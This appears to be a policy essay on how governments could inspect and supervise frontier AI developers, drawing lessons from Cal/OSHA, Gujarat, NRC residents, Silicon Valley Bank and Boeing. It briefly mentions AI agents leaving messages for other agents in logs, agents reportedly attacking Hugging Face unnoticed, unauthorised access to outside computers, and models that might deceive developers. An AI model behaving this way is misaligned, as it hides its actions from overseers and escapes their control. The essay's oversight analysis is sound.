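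If a House committee asked OpenAI how it had tested a model for the Pentagon, the order would require the company to notify the White House even if nothing in the answer was privileged. A question about a commercial chatbot with no government role should fall outside the order. International Business Times UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* reports a warning from the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman that companies could lose government business if they answer without notifying the administration, or face contempt proceedings if they wrongly withhold documents under a valid subpoena. No court has yet ruled on the order, and until one does, a developer with large federal contracts has a strong reason to let the White House decide what Congress sees.

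Transparency laws sometimes reach private contractors. Elon Musk, whose companies develop Grok, co-leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology. Three watchdog groups sued for access to its meetings and records. On 23 November a federal judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque" and ordered that its records be preserved, including those held by MITRE, the private non-profit running the project, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. Congress could write a similar rule into AI contracts. It would require both the developer and the agency to keep records of how they tested and used a model, and it would let inspectors with security clearance read those records without the agency's permission.

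## What has made inspection work in other industries?

Officials have inspected factories, reactors, banks and aircraft makers for decades. In two places, they inspected businesses chosen at random, so researchers could measure the effect of the visits. Researchers have no such random selection to study in nuclear power, banking or aviation, but investigators have examined the worst failures in those industries closely enough to tell whether officials missed the danger, misunderstood it or failed to act on it.

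### Two trials of inspection

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. Injuries at a factory tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate what the inspection achieved.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 eligible workplaces that were not inspected. They matched each inspected firm with one from the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size where they could.

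The inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last for at least five years. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) put the benefit of one inspection at very roughly $230,000 in avoided medical costs, lost production and lost earnings. The researchers found no harm to jobs, pay or sales, although their estimate for sales was imprecise and consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

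One study of workplace inspections counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make employers keep better injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. An AI developer would probably also report more incidents in its first year under inspection. A legislature that judged the inspectorate by those reports could conclude that inspection had made AI less safe. It would need a measure whose reporting inspectors do not influence, such as break-ins reported by the victims.

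More frequent inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the same pollution regulator that took part in the trial of private auditors. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy trials, 481 of 960 factories were randomly assigned to receive extra visits. Each had at least one visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly.

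Most of the extra visits were poorly targeted. When inspectors chose for themselves, they visited half the factories less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to pollute most ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the factories the regulator was willing to punish severely. Duflo and colleagues used a model of the regulator's choices to simulate the effect of both kinds of visit, and estimated that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This estimate is consistent with the experiment's weak result.

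Random visits may have worked better in California because Cal/OSHA fines employers for ordinary violations and makes them fix the hazard, and because a guard for a dangerous machine is cheaper than equipment to clean a factory's waste. Even so, targeting seems to matter in America. The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme. It targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The researchers estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and that better targeting could have more than doubled the number of injuries prevented.

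An AI inspectorate could visit every frontier developer, because there are so few, but it would struggle to choose what to examine inside each one. Suppose a developer runs 300 agent projects, six of which have a serious fault, and officials have time to examine 30. If they choose at random, they will find 0.6 faulty projects on average. If incident reports and complaints narrow the search to 60 projects, including four of the faulty ones, and officials choose 30 of those at random, they will find two on average. They should still check a few projects outside that group, because it leaves out two faulty projects and the company may learn what attracts inspectors.

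### Inspectors who work at the reactor

American nuclear plants have inspectors on site throughout the year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, assigned the first 20 of these "resident inspectors" in 1978. It sped up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant now has at least two. The NRC says the inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch repairs and ask employees about safety concerns.

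The regulation behind the programme, which FindLaw reproduces, gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the plant's security and safety rules. The plant must give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

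Inspectors who spend years with the same people may start to see problems as the company does. The NRC therefore discourages resident inspectors from attending employees' social events and limits how long they can stay at one plant. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised that limit from seven years to ten because the posts were hard to fill. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) also requires residents at nuclear fuel factories to spend a week each year inspecting another site. They must work at least 50 hours a year on late nights, weekends and holidays, without a predictable pattern.

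The nuclear industry's safety record has improved. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and that reactors have had about half as many emergency shutdowns a year since 2020 as in 2000–2004. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that contribute to a 38% cut in inspection hours, but it will keep two resident inspectors at each plant. Every plant had resident inspectors throughout the period, so inspection may be part of the reason for the improvement, and the record does not show that plants can safely do with less of it.

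Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost through a steel cap about six inches thick on top of the reactor. The plant stayed shut for more than two years, according to CBS News.

Plant staff had shown a resident inspector the rust and boric acid on the reactor in 2000. But inspectors did not recognise what the signs meant or fully report them, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Corrosion of this kind was rare. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the case, identifies only two earlier examples, both in 1987. The plant's owner also misled the NRC about its own inspections, and later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case.

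The NRC then acted too slowly. It suspected cracks in the tubes on top of the reactor and wanted the plant to check them by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft account of its actions was unbalanced. On either account, it was not enough to have an inspector at the plant, because somebody also had to connect the rust with the leaks and be willing to shut the reactor before the proof was complete.

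An AI inspector could easily make the same mistake. An official might see an agent leave messages for other agents in a log, dismiss it as a harmless oddity and tell no one. A second official might see the same thing at another developer. The inspectorate would need to collect such oddities in one place and have a specialist review them.

### Thirty-one findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Government insurance covered only 6% of its deposits, so customers had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed it first.

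Federal Reserve supervisors had identified Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it collapsed. According to the Fed's own review, published seven weeks after the collapse, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. They covered its plans for a sudden loss of deposits, its board's oversight of risk and its models of the effects of rising interest rates.

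The supervisors underestimated how dangerous these faults were together. In August 2022 they marked down the bank's management but still rated its ability to meet withdrawals as satisfactory, although they had raised six findings about it nine months earlier. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains that supervisors mainly assess whether a company has a sound process for managing risk, and only sometimes examine the risk itself. This may partly account for the misjudgment, since a long list of faults in a bank's procedures can distract from the fact that most of its depositors could leave in two days. In late 2025 the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork.

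The supervisors' slowness to act was the clearest failure. In the summer of 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems, and they had not finished it when the bank failed. Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The supervisors had the legal power to order changes and the bank still collapsed, so an inspectorate should not be judged by its powers alone.

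A law can set a point at which officials must act. American regulators must step in when a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below fixed levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, which counted as well capitalised until its last days because accounting standards let it leave most of its losses on bonds out of the calculation.

AI has no equivalent of a capital ratio, so a legislature would do better to require supervisors to act when specified events occur. For example, if an AI agent accessed an outside computer without permission, the developer could be required to stop similar tests until officials confirmed that the problem was fixed. The law could also set a deadline for resolving each serious finding. A developer that missed the deadline would lose permission to run the affected model unless a senior official gave written reasons for an extension, so supervisors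 would have to justify delay as well as action.

### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of its certification work. At Boeing, employees whom the company pays check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

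The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

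With the Boeing 737 MAX, the main failure was that officials did not see the danger. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, to assess it independently. Boeing had not presented the software as one complete system in its certification documents, and key documents still described an earlier, weaker version. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline crews would need.

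Some officials knew that MCAS had changed but did not grasp what the change meant for safety. Boeing assumed in its analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond correctly within seconds, and the FAA accepted this. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to a malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash happened before Boeing had finished.

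Flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' staff, so delegation alone does not explain the 737 MAX crashes. But officials who delegate most of the work need to notice when the design changes and have enough practice to question what they receive. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. An AI inspectorate could copy this by conducting every second round of a developer's safety tests itself. It should also require a new review whenever an AI agent gains new permissions, as the 737 MAX's MCAS software in effect did.

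The NRC is also delegating more. It has tested plants' guards with mock attacks since 1991, and every three years since the September 11, 2001 attacks. Under changes approved in spring 2026, the plants will run these exercises themselves, though an NRC official said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the agency was not giving up all control. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the change as a loss of independent inspection. A plant that plans its own mock attack has a reason to choose one its guards can defeat, and a developer testing its own sandbox might likewise choose weak attacks.

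### Would supervision suit AI developers?

Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve their goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Under this plan, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the company accepted supervision. Wills would have supervisors start with regular reports and, if something worried them, ask for more information and observe internal meetings. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. In extreme cases, they could revoke a licence. Companies that were open with supervisors could expect lighter oversight.

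The first condition is plausible. Fixed rules go out of date quickly, and lawsuits usually come after the harm. But no government has tried the most demanding alternative on AI developers, which is to use private auditors whom officials assign, pay and check. The second depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The third looks the weakest, because Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the information and discretion that Wills recommends, and the bank still failed.

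Cost should not be a large obstacle to supervising AI companies closely. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* observes that only nuclear power and finance receive supervision this intensive, because it is worth paying for only when accidents would do great damage and companies are few. In 2014 the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. The essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so teams of that size would need between 45 and 120 people. The companies could pay for these teams through fees, as banks do.

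Finding those people would be harder, as the EU AI Office's hiring problems suggest. The NRC struggles to staff its resident posts even though reactor technology changes slowly and many universities teach it. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, and it has opened the posts to people without engineering backgrounds.

Measures against capture would make the shortage worse. Wills suggests reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for one they supervised. Many engineers would refuse a government job on those terms. "Horizontal" examinations, in which one team asks several developers the same question, have less of this drawback. A team that tested every developer's sandbox with the same attacks would learn which was weakest, and would be less likely to accept one company's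 view of what is normal.

The speed of AI development is Wills's main reason for preferring supervision to fixed rules, but it also makes the nuclear inspection routine too slow. The NRC lets a fuel factory with a single resident inspector go up to ten consecutive working days without an inspector. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and the company did not know about it at the time. A resident inspector would probably not have known either. Supervisors would need automatic alerts from the developer's monitoring systems, like those the private body that polices American stockbrokers gets from trading records. Programs would miss more in agents' logs, though, because the logs lack the standard format of trading records.

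The lack of agreed standards is a more difficult objection. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage, and banks can estimate how much they might lose on a bad day. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI model is safe. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because officials can learn before they write rules. That is right about gathering information, but the lack of standards also makes it harder to stop a model. If supervisors hesitated to act against a bank with established measures of risk, they may hesitate longer when a developer can reply that no accepted standard forbids what it is doing.

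Officials could start by looking for faults they can recognize without a theory of AI safety, such as the accidental internet access on Anthropic's test machines. As the science improves, they could also judge whether a model might deceive its developers.

AI developers also have few pipes or valves for a resident inspector to look at. Even in nuclear power, seeing the plant in person matters less than it once did. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. For an AI supervisor, the closest equivalent to walking around the plant would be an employee-level account that showed live settings, permissions and logs. Working on site would still help, because employees may talk more freely to an official they know.

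| Feature | Evidence from other industries | Does it carry over to AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | Nuclear plants have become safer with residents on site, but there is no comparison group; residents at Davis-Besse missed what the rust meant | Partly: live access to systems matters more than a desk, and alerts must cover nights and weekends |
| Surprise | California's visits normally came without warning and cut injuries by 9.4%, but no trial compared them with announced visits | Yes, for settings and logs; American officials would usually need a warrant to enter, because courts probably do not yet treat AI as closely regulated |
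| Discretion over what to inspect | Strong: in Gujarat, chosen visits cut pollution an estimated three times as much as random ones | Yes, with some random checks, since officials have little experience of where AI faults occur |
| Power to stop work | Officials had it at Davis-Besse, Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing, and used it late each time | Yes, if the law sets events and deadlines that force a decision |
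| Staff rotation | Common in nuclear power and banking, but its effect is hard to isolate; the NRC relaxed its limit to fill posts | Partly: experts are scarce, so short exchanges and joint examinations of several developers may work better |
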